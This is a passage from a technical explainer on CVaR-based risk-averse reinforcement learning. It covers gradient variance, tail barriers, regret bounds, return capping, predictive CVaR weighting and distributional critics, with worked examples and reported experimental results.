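$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m}{\alpha}-g^2\right).$$

For fixed $m$ and $g$, halving a small α roughly doubles the variance. In practice, $m$ and $g$ change with α because the weights $R-v$ are smaller when the tail is short. But $m$ is never smaller than $g^2$, so the variance is at least $(1/\alpha-1)/N$ times the squared gradient, however similar the kept trajectories are.

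*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) compares discarding the better trajectories with using an ideal sampler that draws only from the worst α share, so that every trajectory is usable. It proves that the ideal sampler's variance is at most α times the ordinary sampler's. At α = 0.05, the ordinary sampler therefore has at least 20 times the variance for the same number of simulations.

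Both results assume that VaR is known. In reality the program estimates it from the batch, with a standard error of roughly

$$\frac{1}{f(v)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}},$$

where $f(v)$ is the density of returns at the threshold. Suppose that returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, close to the spread of the hopper's returns after training at α = 1. With 240 trajectories, the standard error of VaR is about 110 at α = 0.1 and 136 at α = 0.05. The weights $R-v$ have an average size of 473 and 418 respectively, so the error grows from 23% to 33% of a typical weight. It also shifts every weight in the batch by the same amount, so it does not average out over the kept trajectories.

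### Good actions in discarded trajectories

Suppose that a robot has to push a puck on a table whose friction is uncertain. It can push fast, push gently or not push at all. A fast push works well unless the table is slippery, a gentle push works moderately well on every table, and not pushing always earns the same poor return. A batch of ten attempts might look like this:

| Action | Current probability | Returns in the batch |
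|---|---|---|
| Fast push | 0.6 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 10, 0 |
| No push | 0.3 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Gentle push | 0.1 | 60 |

The best policy for CVaR at α = 0.2 is to push gently every time, which gives a CVaR of 60. But the CVaR policy gradient keeps only the returns of 0 and 10, with weights of −10 and 0. The update correctly makes fast pushes less likely, but it contains no information about what to do instead. Most policies with a few discrete actions give each action a score and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. In such a policy, penalizing fast pushes raises the score for not pushing three times as much as the score for gentle pushes, because not pushing is currently three times as common.

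The ordinary policy gradient would use all ten returns. With the batch mean of 49 as the baseline, the gentle push gets a weight of +11 and each attempt without a push gets −29, so the update favours pushing gently over not pushing. However, it favours fast pushes most. Learning the gentle push requires both the comparison that the discarded trajectories provide and the caution that comes from the kept ones.

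This problem is called blindness to success. Mead and colleagues attribute it to ranking by return, which does not separate good actions from good luck. In the example, the returns of 90 came from tables that happened not to be slippery, while the return of 60 came from a better action, but the method discards all of them.

Greenberg and colleagues observed the same problem in a simulated maze. A short path to the target leads through a guarded zone, and a longer path avoids it. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points that averages 32. An agent that always takes the short path loses 6.4 points to the guard on average, but about 76 points in the worst 5% of episodes. The long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05, even though the short path has the higher average return.

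During training with the standard CVaR method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, and the agent did not learn to prefer the long path. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst episodes, which all had a return of exactly −32.

### When the worst returns are equal

The policy stops updating when the lowest returns in a batch are identical. Suppose that in the puck example the updates have eliminated fast pushes, and the robot now does nothing in 75% of attempts and pushes gently in the other 25%. In a batch of ten at α = 0.2, the two lowest returns will almost always both be 20. The estimated VaR is then 20, so both kept trajectories have a weight of zero. The indicator removes the gentle pushes, so the policy does not change.

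A better gradient estimator would not help, because the true gradient is also zero. If the robot does nothing in 74% of attempts instead of 75%, every outcome in its worst fifth still has a return of 20. CVaR starts to rise only when the probability of doing nothing falls below 20%, and no small change to the policy lowers it that far.

Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if every quantile of its return up to level β has the same value:

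$$\mathrm{VaR}_{x}(R)=\mathrm{VaR}_{\beta}(R)\quad\text{for all } x\le\beta .$$

The robot above has a barrier with β = 0.75. Whenever β exceeds α, the only way out is a lucky batch in which the estimated VaR lands above the barrier. The returns at the barrier then get negative weights and learning resumes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of any such batch in $n$ successive updates satisfies

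$$P(\text{escape})\le n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

In any one batch, the estimated VaR can exceed the barrier value only if at most a share α of the sampled returns lie at the barrier, even though the expected share is at least β. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to $e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. Otherwise, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and the argument applies again. Adding up the probabilities over $n$ updates gives the result. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 trajectories per batch, the probability of escaping within a million updates is at most about 1 in 80 million.

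The theorem covers the plain gradient update, but most programs use an optimizer such as Adam, which carries over part of the previous updates and so keeps changing the policy for a while after the gradient vanishes. In the maze, this momentum did not carry the policy across the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues found this unsurprising because the earlier updates had pushed the policy towards the barrier.

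Whether the CVaR gradient vanishes depends largely on the robot's reward. The puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues gets an undiscounted return of −100 in every attempt where the puck never reaches its target. If an untrained arm succeeds in 5% of attempts, the other 95% have the same return, and CVaR training at any α below 0.95 has almost nothing to learn from. Domain randomization would still learn from the successes. The hopper's reward includes its forward speed, which makes exact ties unlikely. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* points out that analyses that assume continuous rewards often overlook the vanishing gradient.

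### A small α from the start

Training can also go wrong when the worst returns differ from one another. EPOpt's learning was unstable without its warm-up at α = 1. Rajeswaran and colleagues attributed this to updates that mostly penalise poor trajectories. With only a few trajectories in each update, these penalties also push the policy in erratic directions.

One likely result of discarding the better trajectories is a policy that avoids disasters by doing very little, or by taking expensive precautions all the time. Greenberg and colleagues trained policies to decide how many computer servers to run as demand varied, with rare sudden peaks. Ordinary training produced a policy that ran four servers by default and handled the peaks badly. The policy trained with the standard CVaR method ran eight at all times. The policy trained with their own method, CeSoR, normally ran five and added more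 during peaks. It achieved a better CVaR than the constant eight, so the extra caution was wasteful even by the standard method's own objective. Because CeSoR both lowers α gradually and simulates difficult conditions more often, the comparison does not show how much of the standard method's over-caution came from starting at a small α.

Caution can also interfere with exploration, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions never finds out that some of them are safe. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, noted that little was known about how to explore when the goal is a good CVaR. Although the goal is a cautious policy, their method is optimistic during learning and moves some probability from the lower tail of the estimated return distribution to the upper tail.

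Starting at α = 1 and lowering it gradually is simpler, and it lets the policy learn from successes early on. But Mead and colleagues warn that training may get stuck on the policy that is best on average if that policy is very different from the best one for CVaR. This happened in the maze when Greenberg and colleagues lowered α gradually without changing how they sampled episodes. The agent saw successful episodes on the long path but learned to take the short one. They report that starting from a policy trained in the ordinary way has the same effect.

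### What no algorithm can avoid

A better algorithm might avoid all of these costs, or some of them might be inherent in learning about rare outcomes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. They consider problems with S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, and measure regret. In each training episode, the policy in use falls short of the best achievable CVaR by some amount, and regret is the sum of these shortfalls over K episodes. For any α below one half and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least a constant times

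$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}},$$

provided that K is large enough. Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode. Bringing it down to ε therefore takes on the order of $SA/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ episodes in the hardest problems, and halving α doubles the number.

The proof uses pairs of options that are hard to tell apart but have very different CVaR. Suppose two controllers return 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one fails in 5% of attempts while the other fails in 4%. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of the first controller's outcomes are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. The worst 5% of the second's contain four failures for every success, so its CVaR is 0.2. To choose correctly, a learner must distinguish the two failure rates. The number of trials this takes is roughly proportional to the inverse of the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions, and that inverse is about 830.

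At α = 0.2, the same gap in CVaR corresponds to failure rates of 20% and 16%, and the inverse KL divergence is only about 180. In general, a gap of Δ in CVaR corresponds to a difference of αΔ in failure rates, which takes on the order of $1/(\alpha\Delta^2)$ trials to detect. The same limit applies to an algorithm that keeps every successful trial, because its data still contain few failures.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses every episode, whatever its return, to estimate the transition probabilities. It then plans a policy from the estimates, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It tracks the reward collected so far by adding to the state the amount still needed to reach a target return. Its average shortfall goes to zero as training continues, so it cannot stay stuck behind a tail barrier or remain blind to a better action. The CVaR objective therefore does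 not make these two failures inevitable; they come from following its gradient in small steps. But the algorithm counts visits to individual states, which is impractical for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements.

Its regret matches the lower limit if the returns have a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some positive value. Without this assumption, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of $1/\sqrt\alpha$ in regret, or $1/\alpha$ in episodes. The difficulty is again estimating VaR. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1. The median is 0 under the usual definition, but half the time the sample median is 1, no matter how many tosses it is based on. For single-step choices, they avoid the problem by estimating CVaR without identifying the quantile, and reach the best possible rate for any distribution of rewards.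 They left open whether this was possible over many steps. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) takes up that question.

A simulator offers more control than a real machine because a program can start it in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) studies a learner that can request a sample of the next state for any state and action. Its objective is stricter than the one used so far because it applies CVaR at every step instead of once to the total return. The required number of samples still grows at least as fast as $1/\alpha$ when α is small, because choosing the starting state does not make a rare outcome more frequent once the action is taken.

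The engineer can avoid this limit only by controlling the source of the rare outcomes. Suppose that each controller fails only when friction is below a threshold, that the two thresholds differ slightly, and that the engineer can set the friction and knows its distribution. The engineer could then find each threshold in a few runs by searching over friction values, instead of waiting for slippery tables to turn up by chance, and could calculate both failure rates from the known distribution. Domain randomization usually provides this control, since the engineer chose $P(\xi)$, but the standard CVaR method does not use it.

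As α approaches 0, the lower limits grow without bound. Deng and colleagues show that, for the pure worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough if nothing is known about how rare the worst transition may be. The proof compares a machine that never fails with one that fails very rarely. A machine that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 attempts without a failure, so the data would usually look the same for both machines, although their worst-case returns are completely different. For any larger number of attempts, a rarer failure would be just as hard to detect. Max-min training over a set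 of simulator settings avoids this problem only to the extent that the engineer lists the bad settings in advance.

### When simulation is cheap

Many simulators now run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, which makes discarded trajectories less of a concern for the noise in the updates. Simulating 4,800 trajectories at α = 0.05 leaves 240 for the update, and in the example with normally distributed returns it reduces the standard error of VaR from 136 to about 31. Wang and colleagues' lower limit on the number of episodes still applies, but parallel simulators can supply plenty of episodes. Parallel simulation helps less at very small α, since keeping 240 trajectories at α = 0.01 takes 24,000 simulations for every update, and it helps even less if the simulation is slow.

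Larger batches can also reduce whatever instability in early training comes from noise. They do not supply the positive examples that an untrained policy needs, because the better trajectories still fall outside the worst share and are discarded. Greenberg and colleagues likewise note that in the maze, a larger batch would not have put the long path into the updates.

When the tail is flat, learning restarts only after a lucky error in the VaR estimate, and larger batches make such errors less likely because the batch size N appears in the exponent of their bound. For the robot that does nothing in 75% of attempts, the chance that learning restarts is about 3 in 100,000 in a batch of ten and below 1 in $10^{26}$ in a batch of 100.

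## Capping returns instead of discarding trajectories

Larger batches cannot supply the good examples that CVaR training discards. Mead and colleagues propose a simple alternative called return capping. It keeps every trajectory but replaces any return above a cap C with C itself, so the policy maximises the average capped return:

$$J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R(\tau),C)\big].$$

Successful trajectories stay in the update, but a return above the cap earns no extra credit. In the puck example, where a fast push usually returned 90 but sometimes 10 or less, the average capped return of each action depends on the cap as follows:

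| Cap | Fast push | No push | Gentle push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | 41.7 | 20 | 60 |
| 25 | 18.3 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Without a cap, the fast push narrowly wins. With a cap of 60, the clear winner is the gentle push, which is also the best policy for CVaR at α = 0.2. The gentle push still wins with a cap of 25, but by only 5 points over not pushing. With a cap of 20 the two tie, so training does not favor the gentle push over not pushing.

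### Why the right cap gives the right policy

The cap of 60 is the VaR of the best policy. Mead and colleagues prove that this choice works in general. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest possible CVaR at level α, and set $C=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)$. The mean of a random quantity is the average of its quantiles, so the capped objective of any policy π is

$$J^C(\pi)=\int_0^1\min\big(\mathrm{VaR}_x(\pi),C\big)\,dx .$$

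The proof splits this integral at α and finds an upper limit for each part. Capping never raises a return, so the lower part satisfies

$$\int_0^\alpha\min\big(\mathrm{VaR}_x(\pi),C\big)\,dx\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*).$$

The upper part cannot exceed $(1-\alpha)C$, because no capped return exceeds $C$. The policy $\pi^*$ reaches both limits. Its quantiles below level $\alpha$ are at most $C$, so the cap does not change them, and its quantiles above $\alpha$ are at least $C$, so the cap sets them to $C$. Any other policy that maximises the capped objective must also reach both limits. To reach the first limit, its CVaR must equal that of $\pi^*$. This completes the proof.

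*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* derives the same objective from a standard formula that expresses CVaR as a maximum over thresholds $y$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_y\Big\{\,y-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y-R,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The maximum occurs at $y=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$. Since $\min(R,C)=C-\max(C-R,0)$, fixing $y=C$ gives a lower limit on CVaR for any cap:

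$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\;\ge\;C-\frac{C-J^C(\pi)}{\alpha}.$$

Raising the average capped return therefore raises a lower bound on CVaR for any fixed cap, though a poorly chosen cap makes the bound loose. For the batch of ten returns (100, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 30 and 10) at α = 0.2, a cap of 30 gives an average of 28 and a bound of 20, which is the exact CVaR. A cap of 80 gives an average of 65 and a bound of only 5.

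The cap does not need to be exact to rank policies correctly. The cautious policy, which returns 65 in every setting, has a higher average capped return than the riskier policy with these ten returns at every cap between 10 and 80. The two tie at a cap of 80, and the riskier policy has the higher average above 80.

### Where the improvement comes from

Capping does not by itself produce a better gradient than discarding. The ordinary policy gradient of the capped objective, with a constant baseline $b$, is

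$$\nabla_\theta J^C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\min(R(\tau),C)-b\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Suppose that C and $b$ both equal the current policy's VaR. The weight is then $R-C$ for trajectories at or below VaR and zero for the rest. Tamar and colleagues derived the same weights, so the result is exactly α times the CVaR gradient. The factor α appears because the average now runs over all N trajectories instead of the worst αN. A different constant baseline would change the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value, since every trajectory stays in the average.

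In the batch of ten returns, a cap of 30 gives a weight of −20 to the trajectory that returned 10 and zero to all others, as the CVaR policy gradient does. With a cap of 80, four trajectories have non-zero weights: −10 for the return of 70, −20 for 60, −50 for 30 and −70 for 10. The update can therefore use more of the batch than the CVaR policy gradient only if the cap is above the current VaR.

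The CVaR policy gradient at α = 0.5 gives the same weights as a cap of 80. More generally, when returns are continuous, capping them at C follows the CVaR gradient at a risk level equal to the current share of returns below C. As the policy improves, fewer returns fall below the cap, so this risk level drops, reaching α when the policy's VaR reaches C. A fixed cap therefore gradually makes the objective stricter, at a pace that depends on the policy's progress. EPOpt's warm-up makes a similar change abruptly, after a fixed 100 iterations.

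A high enough cap also restores learning when the worst returns are equal. The puck-pushing robot does nothing in 75% of attempts. A cap of 20 leaves no gradient, but a cap of 60 gives those attempts a weight of −40 relative to the cap, so the policy starts to push.

The second improvement comes from the choice of baseline. The standard CVaR gradient needs VaR as its baseline, but a capped update can use any of the usual baselines without bias, including a learned estimate of each state's value. If the cap is 80 and the baseline is the capped average of 65, each of the six best trajectories gets a weight of +15, so the update directly encourages their actions.

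### Rewards for single steps

A learned value estimate works best when the program knows which step earned the reward. Mead and colleagues therefore divide the capped return among the steps. If $R_t$ is the reward accumulated up to and including step $t$, the adjusted reward is

$$r_t^{\text{cap}}=\min(R_t,C)-\min(R_{t-1},C).$$

Suppose that the cap is 60 and a trajectory has rewards of 40, 30, −20 and 10. The accumulated reward is 40, then 70, 50 and 60, and capping changes the 70 to 60. The adjusted rewards are therefore 40, 20, −10 and 10, which add up to the capped return of 60. The last 10 points of the second reward do not count because they are above the cap, and neither do the first 10 points of the later loss. The adjusted reward depends on the reward accumulated so far, which the state already includes.

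When the cap C is negative, the adjusted rewards add up to the capped return minus C. Subtracting C does not affect which policy is best, because C is the same for every trajectory. However, the agent's adjusted reward is zero at each step until its accumulated reward falls below the cap.

The sum matches the capped return only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* therefore runs return capping without discounting, but Mead and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99. In the six-step betting game described below, the discount makes little difference. In a maze, a reward 100 steps into the episode counts for 37% of its value, so the training objective differs from the one in the proof.

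### Estimating the cap

The VaR of the best policy is unknown before training. Mead and colleagues start from the VaR of the current policy, estimated from each batch, and smooth it over successive updates:

$$C_k=C_{k-1}+\eta\,\big(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\pi_{k-1})-C_{k-1}\big).$$

The experiments used step sizes η from 0.2 to 0.8. With η = 0.2, a cap of 50 moves to 46 when the new VaR estimate is 30.

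A cap above the current VaR matters most while the policy improves, but the VaR is then rising and this moving estimate trails below it. As a result, fewer trajectories than the worst α share may fall below the cap. If the worst returns are all equal, the cap settles at their value and learning stops.

The method therefore also sets a minimum for the cap C. A minimum is valid if it does not exceed the VaR of the best policy. The CVaR of any policy is a valid minimum, because it is at most the best policy's CVaR, which is at most the best policy's VaR. An engineer can often work out what a robot scores by doing nothing, and this score is also a valid minimum. With the cap at that score, however, doing nothing would look as good as a modest success, so Mead and colleagues suggest a slightly higher minimum. They assume the higher minimum is still valid, reasoning that a task worth learning must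 have a policy that beats doing nothing. In the puck example, this means raising the cap from 20 to 25.

### Results on five tasks

Mead and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can gain from changing the action probabilities. They compared return capping with the plain CVaR policy gradient and with a stronger baseline of their own, CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO to only the worst α share of trajectories and fits its value estimate to the same share. CVaR-PPO is close to EPOpt with PPO in place of TRPO and no warm-up.

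Mead and colleagues counted all simulated steps in the comparison. Because the discarding methods learn from fewer trajectories, they tried these methods with smaller updates and with fewer updates on larger batches, and reported whichever worked better.

In the betting game, the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time has the highest expected return, about 252 tokens, but loses all 16 tokens in 74% of games. Betting nothing always returns zero. At α = 0.2, return capping had a better CVaR than either baseline. The plain CVaR policy gradient learned to bet almost nothing, even though a more skilful policy can profit in most of its worst games.

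The second task is a road network in which a car has to reach a goal at low cost. A stretch of highway costs 1, 2 or 18 points, and a stretch of lane costs 7 or 8, so lanes are more predictable but usually cost more. At α = 0.05, CVaR-PPO performed much like return capping in six of eight runs, and the plain CVaR policy gradient took considerably longer. In the other two CVaR-PPO runs, the car never learned to reach the goal. These two runs are the best evidence for return capping on this task, but Mead and colleagues left them out of their main plot and included them in an appendix.

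Reliability differed most in a continuous version of the guarded maze, also at α = 0.05. Mead and colleagues removed Greenberg and colleagues' 32-point limit on step penalties. This increased the penalty for wandering and gave the agent more incentive to make the mistake of taking the short path through the guarded zone.

All six runs with return capping learned the long, safe path. Two of the six CVaR-PPO runs did so, one learned the short path, and three never learned to reach the target. None of the plain CVaR runs reached it. Six runs per method is a small sample, but if capping and CVaR-PPO were equally reliable, eight successes in twelve runs would include all six capping runs about 3% of the time.

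In a discrete version of the maze with α = 0.2, CVaR-PPO also consistently learned the safe path, but return capping needed about half as many simulated steps.

In the last task, Lunar Lander, the agent controls the engines of a simulated spacecraft. Landing on the right side earns a random bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The bonus makes the right side better on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it averages about −70, so the left side is better for CVaR at α = 0.2. Return capping learned to land on the left without excessive caution. CVaR-PPO also landed on the left but remained very conservative, and the plain CVaR policy gradient found no successful policy.

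Mead and colleagues also tested the method from *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) on Lunar Lander. The method combines a policy trained for average return with an adjustable one, which helps when average return and CVaR call for the same action in most states. In this task, the two objectives favour landing on opposite sides, and the combined policy landed on the right.

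These results suggest that the two sources of improvement matter on different tasks. On the road network, most of CVaR-PPO's gain over the plain gradient comes from its value estimate and from assigning credit to single steps, since adding the cap changed little in the runs that succeeded. In the continuous maze, these features were not enough without also keeping the better trajectories. The paper gives the number of runs only for these two tasks, so the reliability of the other results is harder to judge.

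### Why a lower minimum cap can work better

Mead and colleagues tried three minimum caps on each task: the score of a very simple policy, the CVaR of the policy that is best on average, and the VaR of the best CVaR policy. The simple policy does nothing or, on the road network, acts at random. The proof requires the third cap, but an engineer would not normally know its value.

| Task | Simple policy | Best average policy | Best CVaR policy | Effect on training |
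|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0 | −16 | 16 | highest cap best, all three better than the baselines |
| Road network | −256 | 6 | 27 | little difference |
| Continuous maze | −151 | −54 | −3.7 | lowest cap best |
| Discrete maze | −90 | −40 | −4 | lowest cap best |
| Lunar Lander | −128 | 200 | 270 | lowest cap unreliable |

In both mazes, the theoretically correct cap gave the worst results. Mead and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the long path. With a high cap, every step lowers the capped return, so the agent quickly settles on the short path and stops exploring. With a low cap, the agent can at first take extra steps without penalty, provided that its return stays above the cap.

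In the discrete maze, reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1, so the long path of 14 steps always returns −4. The short path of 6 steps returns 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 because of the guard. With returns capped at −4, the average is −4 for the long path and about −12 for the short one. The long path is better under the cap, but failing to reach the target within 100 steps returns −100. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from finding either path, and the short one is easier to find.

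At a cap of −90, the two paths differ by less than 0.01 points, so the agent first learns only to reach the target in reasonable time. As its VaR improves, the cap rises. At −20, the short path is 3.6 points worse, and the long path's eight extra steps still don't lower its capped return. The cap's low minimum gives the agent time to discover the long path before the guard has much effect.

Lunar Lander needs a higher minimum. The lowest one did not reliably lead to the best policy, so Mead and colleagues used the CVaR of the policy that is best on average, which they first had to train. This took 400,000 simulated steps, on top of the 1.5 million used to train the capped policy. They included a learning curve that counts the extra steps. On a robot, a policy from ordinary domain randomization could provide the same minimum, and many engineers would train one anyway for comparison. But a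 higher minimum can make training worse, as it did in the mazes, and no rule yet predicts which tasks need a low one. Return capping also failed to find the risk-averse path in some maze runs of the 2026 comparison with quantile gradients.

### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad outcome

Another way to keep every trajectory is to weight its rewards by how likely it was, at each step, to end among the worst. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, start from the total reward in the tail. Let $v$ be the policy's VaR, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the final return will be at or below $v$, given everything that has happened up to and including step $t$. If returns are continuous, then

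$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}[R\le v]\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t\,r_t\Big].$$

The second step replaces a trajectory's final weight of 0 or 1 with the expected value of that weight at the time of each reward. For example, two hopper trajectories might be identical for 60 steps, after which one hopper stumbles and the other keeps going. The standard method uses all the rewards from the trajectory with the stumble and none from the other. With predicted weights, the first 60 rewards have the same weight in both trajectories, perhaps 0.1. After that, the weights rise towards 1 in the trajectory with the stumble and fall towards 0 in the other.

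The program uses supervised learning to train a predictor that estimates the probability that a trajectory will end in the tail. The predictor's inputs are the next state and the reward so far, measured relative to the current VaR estimate. After each batch, the program updates the policy, the VaR estimate and the predictor together. Any standard policy gradient method can update the policy once the rewards are reweighted.

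Kim and Min tested the method on a continuous version of blackjack with α = 0.1. The player adds random numbers between 0 and 4 and has to stop before the total exceeds 21. The best stopping point is between 16 and 17 for the average return and about 14.2 for CVaR. At the stopping point with the best average return, the variance of the gradient estimate was 33.7, compared with 96.9 for the estimator of Tamar and colleagues. At the CVaR optimum, it was 6.7 compared with 24.7. A version of the new method without predicted weights had almost the same variance as the older estimator, so the predictions account for the improvement. Reducing the variance to a third has about the same effect as tripling the batch size. This gain is substantial but well below the factor of ten that an ideal sampler could provide at α = 0.1.

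The method also earned a higher cumulative return than the other methods in a stock-trading test using 990 days of price data. We can learn little about CVaR from this result, because the objective combined the average return with a small CVaR term and the plot shows only cumulative return.

The predicted weights also introduce bias. Both the probabilities and the VaR estimate depend on the policy, so an exact gradient needs correction terms. Kim and Min include such terms but multiply them by constants chosen in advance, 0.3 for blackjack and 0 for trading. In a single-step task, $p_t$ is 0 or 1, and the correct multiplier is VaR. Setting it to 0 gives the estimate without a baseline, which Tamar and colleagues showed to be wrong. The blackjack policy still settled near the right stopping point.

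Better predictions do not fix blindness to success, because the weights approach zero once a trajectory is clearly going well. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) applies the same idea to a method that learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. To find good behaviour, the agent also varies how cautious it is from one training episode to the next. In a grid with obstacles, it still settled on poor routes when it learned from scratch. It found the safer routes only when it started from estimates fitted to a policy trained for the average return. It then reached a CVaR of −55.8 at α = 0.1, roughly halfway between the average-return policy's −58.4 and the best possible value of −53.3.

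### Uncertain rewards and uncertain physics

The five return-capping tasks vary rewards or costs, and none varies a robot's dynamics parameters between episodes. The continuous maze adds noise to the agent's movements, but the noise follows the same distribution in every episode. In most of the tasks, the agent can avoid the risk by choosing a different route or landing site, but a robot cannot avoid its own mass or joint friction. It needs one policy that works across the whole range of these values, even though a motion that suits a heavy torso may be wrong for a light one.

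The method needs only the returns, so it could be used with randomized physics. A program could follow EPOpt's steps but cap the returns instead of discarding trajectories. For the hopper, a plausible cap would be 2848, the 10th-percentile return that EPOpt reached at α = 0.1. Under domain randomization, between a quarter and a half of the returns were below this level. In a batch of 240 trajectories, about 60 to 120 would therefore get non-zero weights, even with the cap as the baseline, compared with the 24 that EPOpt keeps. The policy would also need the reward accumulated so far as an input, which a real hopper would have to estimate from its sensors because the reward depends on its forward speed.

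Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used return capping with varied physics as a baseline for their own method. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with randomized joint gains, joint damping and sensor noise, using α = 0.25 and ten runs per method. They report that return capping tended to learn less from successes because it gives less emphasis to high-return trajectories. Their own method, which maximises the average return subject to a limit on CVaR, ended up close to ordinary PPO. However, the training curves show the average return, so they favour methods that optimise the average over return capping, which optimises the worst quarter of returns.

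## Learning from the whole return distribution

Return capping keeps every trajectory but ignores the part of any return above the cap. Other methods estimate the full distribution of possible returns and choose actions that improve its low end. The estimates come from a critic, the part of a learning program that predicts the future reward from a given state. An ordinary critic predicts only the average of that reward, while a distributional critic predicts its full distribution and can learn from any step of any trajectory, regardless of outcome.

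### Estimating quantiles

A common kind of distributional critic outputs one number for each of a fixed set of quantile levels, for example 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. To learn the quantile at level β, the program compares its estimate θ with a sampled return $R$ and makes a small correction with step size η:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(\beta-\mathbf{1}[R<\theta]\big).$$

Quantile regression raises the estimate by ηβ when a return is at or above it and lowers it by η(1 − β) when a return is below it. At β = 0.2, one low return offsets four high ones, so the estimate settles where a fifth of the returns lie below it.

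For the ten returns used earlier (100, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 30 and 10), a critic with ten quantile levels would learn 10 at level 0.05, 30 at level 0.15, and so on. The average of the quantiles at levels below α estimates CVaR. At α = 0.2, this average is (10 + 30)/2 = 20, which is the exact CVaR.

The program can learn before an episode ends. When an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the program discounts each quantile it has learned for $s'$, adds $r$, and treats the results as sampled returns. One step therefore supplies a target for every quantile, and the program can reuse steps stored from earlier policies.

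Low quantiles are still hard to learn because the outcomes that determine them are rare. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there has been little theory on how much learned quantiles vary from sample to sample. A neural network can also output quantiles in the wrong order, for example with the 5% estimate above the 15% estimate, which makes the CVaR estimate meaningless. Luo and colleagues fix this by sorting the outputs.

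When there are only a few discrete actions, a cautious policy usually calculates each action's CVaR from the low quantiles of its return and takes the action with the highest CVaR. For continuous actions such as joint torques, a separate policy network learns to choose actions that raise the critic's CVaR estimate.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, is an early example of the second approach. Its critic learns only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, which gives CVaR directly:

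$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The policy receives α as an input, so the user can choose how cautious it should be after training.

Assuming that returns are normally distributed is a serious restriction, as *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes. The ten returns have a mean of 71 and a standard deviation of 28, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 32 at α = 0.2, but the actual value is 20. The estimate is too high because the normal distribution doesn't capture the long lower tail, which CVaR is meant to measure.

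### Risk over the whole episode or at every step

Choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state does not generally maximise the CVaR of the whole episode, because CVaR can apply to a sequence of decisions in two ways.

Static CVaR is the quantity used so far, the average of the worst α share of total returns. Dynamic CVaR applies the same operation again at every step:

$$D(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}D(s',a')\,\big].$$

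This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it. A program can solve it step by step, and the best policy depends only on the current state.

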